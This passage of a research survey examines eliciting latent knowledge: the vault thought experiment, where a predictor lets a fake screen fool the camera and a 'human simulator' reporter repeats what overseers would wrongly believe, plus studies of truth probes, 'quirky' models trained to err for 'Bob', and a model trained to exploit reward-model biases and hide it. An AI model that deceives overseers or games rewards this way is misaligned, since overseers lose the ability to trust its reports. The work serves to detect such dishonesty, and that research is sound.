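When models are fine-tuned on documents labeled false or fictional, claims leak from the embedded space into the base on a large scale, as the mental-space view predicts. On that view, an explicit conflict such as a disclaimer should reduce the leakage. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, however, disclaimers reduced it only when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. The claims behaved rather like Fauconnier's presuppositions, which rise toward the base until something contradicts them.

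"Leakage" may also be the wrong word, because it implies that the model first kept the claim separate from the base. Below the disclaimer, the documents consisted of plain assertions, and training may have added these directly to the base. Researchers could test this by asking a fine-tuned model whether the documents it learned from were reliable. If it could describe the disclaimer, it would have stored the claim's status without using it; otherwise, it may never have learned the status.

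The fourth view explains this more directly. Krestnikov found that models readily adopt errors that follow one consistent rule, and thousands of documents agreeing that Sheeran won are an error of this kind. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, recognizing an unreliable text is useful because its false attributes are random. The labeled documents are also unreliable, but they all make the same claim, so a model predicts them best by learning it.

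A defender of the base space can accept this as an account of how training fills it, since Fauconnier never required the base space to be accurate. A tool that read the base space perfectly could then still report that Sheeran won the race.

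## Eliciting latent knowledge as the problem of finding the unembedded answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) starts from the case where a model is right about something and its overseers are mistaken. By contrast, a model that has learned from false documents can be honest but wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The system uses a network, called the predictor, to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. It searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to a human, and many of its plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, so that the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must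 represent in some form that the camera no longer shows the room. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that faked the video from all of them.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask the predictor what is going on. They add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter trains on those and has to generalize to the rest. It could learn to do so in two ways:

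- A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the direct translator gives what the human "should believe" and the human simulator gives what the human "would believe". If the thief uses a fake screen, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

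### The operator that the answer leaves out

The human simulator predicts that a human observer would believe that the diamond is in the room, then outputs "The diamond is in the room." It has answered a question about embedded content and dropped the operator "a human observer would believe that". People harmlessly leave out "in the stories" when they talk about Sherlock Holmes, but with the vault, the listener doesn't know that anything has been left out.

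Hintikka's clause makes the difference exact. Let p be the proposition that the diamond is in the room, h the observer and w the situation, and suppose that the predictor is right about w:

- The direct translator says yes if and only if p is true at w.
- The human simulator says yes if and only if Dox(h, w) ⊆ {w′ : p is true at w′}.

| Situation | Where the diamond is | What the observer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
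|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | In the room | In the room | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Gone | Gone | No | No |
| Theft behind a fake screen | Gone | In the room | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, which is also the row that people would label wrongly. In the other rows, adding "the observer believes that" never changes the right answer, so no number of correct labels can show whether the reporter has added it. Zhu and colleagues' stories about Noor have the same structure. When Noor sees the coworker swap the milk, her belief matches the oracle's, so a probe trained only on stories where she sees the swap could be reading either one.

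If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complicated reporters, since a simulator seems to need a whole model of human reasoning. But a more detailed predictor makes translation more complicated without making the human any harder to simulate. The penalty looks even weaker for language models because they already work out what characters in a story believe, and a reporter could reuse that ability.

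The direct translator's answer also leaves out a qualifier, "according to the predictor", since it reports what the predictor represents as true. Any sincere assertion leaves out the same kind of qualifier. Honesty requires only that the answer be unembedded from the predictor's own standpoint, as the direct translator's answer is.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Some variables describe the environment, while others represent an agent's decisions or the utility that training rewards. The agent making a decision can observe the variables with arrows into it, and all the others are latent.

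The main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and gives an answer D. Sunshine, Y, affects all three measurements, but the report doesn't include it. The developers see only the same report, so Y is latent for them too, and the reward can't depend on it directly.

An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, given the observations o,

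Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr_A gives the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. Honesty therefore means reporting one's best guess. A soccer referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% accuracy rate is honest even on the occasion when the linesman is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the matter. It would then be enough to reward true answers, if somebody could always recognize them.

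In practice, an evaluator with limited information gives the reward. Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y. If E is sometimes wrong during training in ways the agent can predict, the agent gets the most reward by repeating those errors, so every optimal agent is dishonest. The main theorem covers the more hopeful case, where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere.

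Suppose, for instance, that the developers judge sunshine by temperature, and that every warm day in the training reports is sunny. The system later receives reports from a hotter country, where warm days are often wet and overcast. The rainfall figure tells it that the sun isn't shining, but the developers would still say that it is. The proof has five steps:

1. Define two goals. U₁ gives 1 point if D is the most probable value of Y given the observations, and U₂ gives 1 point if D = E.
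2. In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. There, the best answer for U₁ scores 0 on U₂, and the reverse.
4. Consider an agent that pursues U₂ everywhere. By step 2, it also does as well as possible on U₁ throughout training.
5. If the training strategy may produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, it may produce this one, which gives the evaluator's answer when the evaluator is wrong.

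Friedl and colleagues conclude that no strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

The proof is sound, but step 5 assumes a lot. The formal theorem applies to a strategy that is "indifferent" between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Feedback on behavior can't separate such agents, but the learning algorithm may still favor one, because gradient descent tends to find simple functions. The theorem would not apply if developers knew that the algorithm favored the direct translator. The result formalizes the worry that the two reporters have the same training loss, but it does not show that ELK is impossible, despite the paper's title.

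### Ways around the theorem

The theorem rules out only certainty, so a method that usually works is still possible. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of the weaker model's mistakes. The paper also proposes describing the evaluator in the prompt. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had solved a one-digit addition problem correctly. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. The prompt stated s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training.

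The researchers then tested the model with an evaluator whose stated suggestibility was zero. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

In semantic terms, the description restores the operator. The model learns what an evaluator of a given kind would accept, and is then tested with a description of one who accepts only the truth. This is a good idea, but the experiment was an easy case, because the reward already favored rejecting wrong answers whenever s was below 1, and anyone can check a one-digit sum. With the vault, nobody can both describe an evaluator who would notice every trick and supply that evaluator's labels.

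Another option is to use the network's internals, which can differ even when two reporters behave identically. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late, because the direct translator needs only the state of the room, while the simulator needs the finished video. In their counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera has been tampered with, it is clear that the human will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter can therefore answer earlier if it says yes once it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that a human will believe it is. The penalty would favor a reporter that answers "p, or a human would believe that p".

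*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more encouraging result. The ambiguity disappears if human concepts are a linear function of the model's features and the situations people understand are varied enough, because linear functions that agree on enough independent examples agree everywhere.

The vault shows how demanding "varied enough" is. Suppose the network has one feature p, which is 1 if the diamond is in the room, and another feature b, which is 1 if a human would believe that it is. Consider the reporters

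answer = k·p + (1 − k)·b

Setting k = 1 gives the direct translator, and setting k = 0 gives the human simulator. If p = b in every training example, every value of k fits perfectly. Determining k requires at least one example where the human would be wrong but someone knows the right label.

People could create such examples by staging thefts that fool other people. Christiano and colleagues object that the reporter could then simulate a better-informed human who would spot any trick people can devise. That reporter would still fail on a trick that relies on physics nobody understands. In this case, the extra data would have changed whose beliefs the reporter gives, but its answers would still be embedded under "believes".

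### When the question uses the wrong guise

Even a reporter that isn't imitating anyone can fail to give the answer if the question describes the diamond in unfamiliar terms. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the agent and the developers use the same variables and language.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at each position (x, y, z) and has no separate variable for where the diamond is. Suppose the vault covers the positions where x is between 0 and 5. After the theft, the predictor has a carbon crystal at (9, 2, 1) and a piece of glass at (2, 2, 1). To answer "Is the diamond in the vault?", a reporter has to:

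1. connect "the diamond" with the carbon crystal;
2. look up the crystal's position, which is (9, 2, 1);
3. connect "in the vault" with values of x from 0 to 5; and
4. answer no, because 9 is outside that range.

A reporter that lacks the first connection may output "I can't tell", yet it could answer correctly if asked whether there was a carbon crystal at (9, 2, 1).

People have similar gaps. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe Jack, who can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H. If someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, however, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H. They argue that a list of Jack's beliefs can't explain this, and that we also need to say under which conditions he can use each piece of information. They do this with an access table, which for the vault would look like this:

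| What someone asks | What the reporter can use |
|---|---|
| Is there a carbon crystal at (9, 2, 1)? | The crystal is at (9, 2, 1) |
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Nothing relevant |

An overseer who asked only the second question might conclude that the predictor didn't know about the theft. This inference relies on Converse Disquotation, the principle that a competent speaker who sincerely declines to accept a sentence doesn't believe what it expresses (*Propositional Attitude Reports*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lois declines to accept "Clark Kent can fly", but Salmon holds that she believes the proposition under another guise, so he has to reject the principle. A Fregean can keep it, but then her refusal shows only that she lacks one particular thought about the man. On either view, the refusal doesn't show that she lacks relevant information.

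The comparison with Frege's puzzle is less exact in other respects. Lois lacks a fact about the world that she could not work out from what she knows about Superman. But the predictor's positions and materials already determine whether the diamond is in the vault. The missing piece may be the meaning of a word or a long calculation. This is closer to believing that there are 91 keys without realizing that there are 7 × 13.

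Christiano and colleagues also restrict their problem to cases in which the AI understands how people use the relevant words. A model that can predict what people would say about diamonds in all kinds of situations has the connection that Lois lacks. If its reporter still gives the wrong answer, ignorance of the word can't explain the error. If the model lacks the connection, it is debatable whether it knew the answer at all.

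"Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, but some human concepts may have no exact counterpart in the AI's model. Suppose people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model contains only viruses, and they ask it whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes if the usual cause of such outbreaks was present, and no if someone had poisoned the guests. This requires a decision about what to count as miasma, because there is no identity between miasma and something else for the AI to discover.

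Rewording the question can help tell the two difficulties apart. A new wording may reach information that the first one missed, as with Jack, but a human simulator will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded, as long as the imagined human would be fooled. The difficulties also reinforce each other, because the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours, the more complicated the direct translator has to be.

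### How different the concepts are likely to be

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, think that people and AI systems largely converge on the same concepts. As evidence, they cite the many recognizable concepts that researchers have found in neural networks. They also argue that because babies learn words from a handful of examples, babies must already have picked out most of the concepts the words could refer to.

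They also prove when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. One agent's variable Λ is then guaranteed to be a function of the other's, whatever the other variable is, if and only if each observation alone determines Λ. For example, we can learn the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from either of two distant parts, and once we know it, the details of one part don't help us predict the other.

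Suppose the vault has a scale under the pedestal as well as a camera. While both work, either one reveals whether the diamond is there, so the human concept meets this requirement. Once someone tampers with the camera, the concept no longer meets it. The theorem tolerates small errors, but if tampering is rare, all the errors could occur when someone tampers. One could choose observations that are harder to tamper with, but the theorem would still show only that a correct translation exists, not that training would find it.

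### Which views make the problem easier

The mental-space view gives the most reason for optimism about the human simulator problem. If a network keeps a base space separate from the spaces for what people believe, it contains an unembedded answer, and the base's special role offers a way to recognize it. Training examples alone won't identify that answer, because an observer's space inherits from the base and matches it wherever the observer is right.

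On the possible-worlds view, one could keep the question's content fixed and change only the index, from the observer's worlds to the actual one. But if "actual" is just another setting of the index, the network may have no internal marker for the setting that gives its own view. The possible-worlds view also makes the problem of mismatched concepts look easier than it is, because it treats two descriptions that are true at the same worlds as the same belief. Elga and Rayo show how to keep sets of worlds but add the conditions under which the information is available, which explains why a question fails.

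Frege's view allows an unembedded answer but makes the second difficulty harder, because every question presents its subject in a particular way. Salmon's version implies that the model has the knowledge whichever name is used, but an overseer would still have to find the guise under which the model can use it.

The fourth view makes ELK hardest for language models. If a model tracks only what different sources support, the human observer and the Assistant are two of those sources, and there may be no further answer for a direct translator to report. The vault's predictor is in a better position because it learns from video rather than from what people say. Tracking the diamond helps it predict the video whenever the theft will have visible effects later, for example if the fake screen tears. If the theft never affects what the camera records, the predictor could represent the fake screen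 without representing whether the diamond is still behind it, and then no reporter could extract the answer.

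## How well elicitation methods tell the model's view from someone else's

A human simulator gives an observer's view instead of the model's. Methods for reading answers from a language model's activations can fail in the same way, because those activations also represent the beliefs of characters and users and the claims in the text. So we can learn little from a method's accuracy until we know which of these views it recovers when they differ.

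### Contrast-consistent search

Human mistakes can enter a probe through its labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a model's view without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No".
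2. Record the activation at the end of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself makes little difference.
3. Use a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability, p(x⁺) or p(x⁻), that the text is true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

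The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer. Burns and colleagues also began some prompts with wrongly answered questions. This greatly reduced the accuracy of only one model, UnifiedQA, which fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

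But nothing in the loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

- the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0, and
- the second is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

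The loss is minimal whether h means "the answer is yes", "Ann thinks the answer is yes" or "the question has an even number of letters".

The theorem shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, and linear probes are more restricted than the probes the proof allows. If a feature shifts both activations in a pair by the same amount, it moves a linear probe's two probabilities in the same direction, which doesn't reduce the loss. For a linear probe to use the feature, the network must already have combined it with the answer, for example by computing whether "Yes" agrees with Ann. Unfortunately, agreement with a character is useful for predicting text, so a language model may well compute it.

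Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and then "I think it is" with one of the two answers. CCS and two other unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A probe trained on the correct labels could still recover the review's sentiment from the activations.

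In this test, CCS gave the embedded answer instead of the actual one. Farquhar and colleagues note a simpler explanation: the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurred twice. CCS failed in a similar way when they ended each text with either "Banana" or "Shed".

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by matching words. Alice dislikes capitalism and misidentifies the topic of any text about a company, but the prompt doesn't state her answer for the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic. It is still unclear whether the probes found Alice's opinion or the model's prediction of the next word, because the two would be the same here.

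Burns has suggested that only a few features behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long, because predicting internet text requires modeling the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Even with a short list, researchers would still have to recognize which entry is the model's own view. Logical coherence can't identify it, since a character's beliefs may be as coherent as the facts.

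Probes can also fail with "not", a simpler operator than "Ann thinks". Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA-30B with plain statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and human labels. When they tested six of these probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five did worse than chance, probably because they were responding to the clause and ignoring "not". Adding some negated statements to the training data helped surprisingly little. Their CCS probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the scoring uses whichever side of the probe fits "true" better. These probes read late layers, which may partly explain the failure.

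### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

The choice of layer mattered in a more encouraging experiment. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained each model separately on each of 12 sets of questions.

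The researchers then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to predict either one. This is the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator. On Bob's prompts, probes from the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but probes from later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

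To measure success, they compared each probe with a floor, a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75% of the gap. CCS recovered 54% when it trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it trained on all the questions, even though using unlabeled questions was supposed to be its advantage.

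Four of the 12 sets embed the claim in a character's belief, as in "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" Bob's rule is that a city is in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive. Sydney's longitude is positive, so the model answers yes. Mallen and colleagues count this answer as untruthful, although it correctly reports what Bob thinks. The probe answers no, which is the truth about Sydney. In this set, the best overall method recovered 92% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, so the model can report Bob's view while its activations still carry the fact.

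But the results don't show that this fact is the model's own view. Alice is always right in these data, so a probe for the truth and a probe for Alice's view would give identical results. Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't simply switch to the model's output when Alice's name replaced his, so the activations may always carry both characters' answers. A better test would make Alice wrong about a subject the model knows well and check whether a probe trained on her other answers matches her answer or the facts.

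Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector on Alice's easy questions to flag unusual activations. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. Such a detector could warn an overseer that the model is speaking for someone else, but it wouldn't provide the right answer.

### Propositional probes

A truth probe classifies statements that somebody has already written. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) aimed to recover the statements themselves. From a text about Alice and Bob, their method produces a list such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and texts describing two people's countries, jobs and favorite foods.

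There are too many possible statements to train a probe for each one, so the method builds them from words. A separate probe for each category, such as names or countries, examines every token. It compares the activation z with a vector uᵢ for each possible value:

P(z) = the value i with the largest uᵢ · z, if that product exceeds a threshold, and "none" otherwise

The method then has to decide which country goes with which person. It does this with a measure of binding similarity based on the binding vectors that tie an entity to its attributes. Feng and colleagues found the relevant directions as follows:

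1. Take a text with two people and two countries, and move the binding vectors to their midpoints. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and gives each answer a probability of about 0.5.
2. Nudge the people's activations in a direction x and the countries' in a direction y, and measure the probability F(x, y) of the correct answers.
3. Calculate how the effect of x on F changes with y. These second derivatives form a matrix H, which shows which pairs of nudges restore the binding.
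4. Decompose the matrix as H = USVᵀ, and keep the directions in U with the largest weights in S.

The similarity between tokens s and t is then

d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

Finally, a lookup algorithm collects all the names in the text. For each country, job or food, it picks the name with the highest similarity and outputs the pair.

The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. On these, the overlap between the probes' output and the correct list was within 10% of what the model achieved when prompted for the facts. The decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's own answers in three other settings: prompt injections (misleading instructions placed in the input), backdoors (wrong behavior that training has tied to a trigger) and gender bias.

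"Faithful" here means matching the input, whether or not the input is true. If the text wrongly says that Bob lives in Peru, LivesIn(Bob, Peru) is a faithful result. The method therefore recovers what the text says, which helps when a model misreports its input but not when the text itself is false.

It also cannot attribute a statement to anyone. The table below shows this for "Carol thinks Bob lives in Peru. Bob lives in Laos." It is derived from the algorithm, not from an experiment, and assumes that the word probes make no mistakes and that each country has the highest similarity to the "Bob" in its own clause.

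| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the names | Carol, Bob (first mention), Bob (second mention) |
| Find the countries | Peru, Laos |
| Pick a name for Peru | Bob (first mention) |
| Pick a name for Laos | Bob (second mention) |
| Output | LivesIn(Bob, Peru), LivesIn(Bob, Laos) |

The list leaves out Carol and records her belief as a fact about Bob. The graph that implied the girl was sick, when a boy only believed it, has the same fault. A monitor might at least notice that the list has Bob living in two places. If the input were only the first sentence, the output would be LivesIn(Bob, Peru), with no sign of the error.

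No change to the activations or probe settings would give the right answer about both Carol and Bob, because every output pairs one name with one value. If "Peru" had a higher similarity to "Carol", the output would include LivesIn(Carol, Peru), which the text doesn't support. If the country probe returned "none" for "Peru" because the word comes under "thinks", the list of facts would be correct but Carol's belief would be missing. The algorithm would need a third slot for the person who holds the belief, and a second similarity measure to fill it.

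### When the model's output is enough

Some information that seems hidden inside a model is already in its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the researchers had altered each of the others with a single edit. The model answered yes every time, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing.

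The model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with a separation score of 0.89. But this difference was above zero in every case, so the model always answered yes. Raising the cutoff above zero increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the model's activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over this measure shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

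With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.82, so part of the probe's success did not depend on logic. This was presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. What sounds plausible is close to what people commonly believe, so such a probe partly recovers the public's view. When the conclusions were altered only by swapping who did what to whom, the score was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, which is better evidence that the model had checked the argument.

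These tasks are artificial, and nobody in them holds a view that conflicts with the model's. Moving the cutoff is unlikely to help when somebody does. Mallen and colleagues' scores don't depend on a cutoff, and their lowest score, 0.53, shows that answers given for Bob hardly rank true statements above false ones. The model's middle layers remain useful in such cases.

### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

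One can also ask a model how likely something is, then check whether its decisions fit the answer. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did this with medical cases. Let p be the probability of a disease that the model states, a the action that it chooses in a separate conversation, and θ whether the patient has the disease. If p contains everything the model knows about the disease, then a should tell us nothing more about θ:

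a ⊥ θ | p

Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of a disease but orders tests for only one group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model has used information that it left out of its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps, but they were small in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could explain a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. Some prompts asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The cases concerned kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. In their main model, the chance of choosing an action depends on a hidden belief z:

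logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

Estimates of z from some of the answers were used to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked a random pair of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of z in these models.

This helps anyone who has to rely on a closed model's answers, but consistent answers don't reveal whose belief they express. A model playing Darwin could give 16 consistent answers about the aether. Smolin and Wilder suggest comparing the beliefs of different candidate believers, such as the base model and one particular conversation. In one illustration, they found that a model's belief changed meaningfully as it reasoned. The same comparison could show whether z changes when the prompt introduces a character or mentions what the user thinks.

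Yamin and colleagues' test could sometimes detect a human simulator. If a system reports that the diamond is safe but its actions vary with whether someone has stolen it, the system has information that it isn't reporting. But the test requires the true outcomes, and nobody has them when a fake screen hides the theft.

### Personas trained to confess

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Neither the prompt nor the training texts stated the word. The researchers could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. This shows that a model can contain information that it doesn't state. However, the experiment included no rival view about the word, so it didn't test whether these methods can tell the model's view from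 someone else's.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used a harder case in *Split Personality Training*. They worked with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward model (the network that scores answers during training) and never to admit it. One of these biases favors answers that mention a country's population in parentheses.

Dietz and colleagues trained a second persona, the "honest persona", in a small set of extra weights. These weights are off while the model answers a user. Afterward, a special token and an instruction activate the persona, which reviews the answer and passes or fails it.

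| Reviewer | Answers that exploit a bias: caught | Clean answers: passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama is a useful control because it shows how much a reader can detect from the answer alone. It is an imperfect one because only the honest persona was trained as a reviewer. The written reviews are more convincing because some of them name the invented bias behind an answer, which an outside reader could not know.

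It is less clear whether the persona reports why the model wrote the answer. In the most accurate version, the extra weights are active from the beginning of the text, so the model processes the whole conversation again in a changed state. Another version keeps the activations from when the model wrote the answer, but it was less accurate, averaging 84.8% to 87.3%. The persona may therefore be recognizing signs of a bias it knows about, as a well-informed critic would, rather than remembering a motive.

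Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a general problem with asking a model afterward what it had in mind. As in Shanahan and colleagues' game of 20 questions, a model that names its secret object when asked may not have chosen it beforehand. Its report can be true of what it favors now without being true of what it had in mind earlier. Shkolnikov also warns against treating the goal of a character in the prompt as the model's own, and the same caution applies to a character's beliefs.

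### Six sentences that a reporter should get right

None of these experiments compares the full range of operators. A simple test would take one clause the model has no prior information about, such as "the key is in the drawer", and change only the words around it. The table gives the right verdicts if the narrator is reliable and the text contains nothing else. "Open" means the text doesn't settle the question.

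| Text | Is the key in the drawer? | Does Ann think it is? |
|---|---|---|
| The key is in the drawer. | Yes | Open |
| The key isn't in the drawer. | No | Open |
| Ann thinks the key is in the drawer. | Open | Yes |
| Ann knows the key is in the drawer. | Yes | Yes |
| In the story, the key is in the drawer. | Open | Open |
| If the key is in the drawer, Ann will find it. | Open | Open |

A reporter that reads only the clause would answer "yes" to the first question in every row and be right twice. One that answers "open" for every operator except "not" would be right five times and fail only on "knows". The "knows" row is the best check on whether a reporter distinguishes factive verbs from others. The question about Ann checks that the reporter has kept the clause, since a reporter that lost it could still get the rest of her row right.

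CCS isn't suited to this test because the second term of its loss pushes the probe toward a definite answer even where the text gives none. A reporter needs either a third verdict besides true and false or a well-calibrated probability. In Ann's case, that probability could reasonably be above 0.5, since people are often right about where their keys are.

The grid can't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator, because anyone who reads these sentences would give the same verdicts. A test that distinguishes them needs an overseer who has less information than the model. Suppose the overseer has read only "The key is in the drawer", while the model's input also includes "Ben then moved it to the safe" and the information that the overseer hasn't read that sentence. Asked whether the key is in the drawer, a direct translator answers no and a human simulator answers yes.
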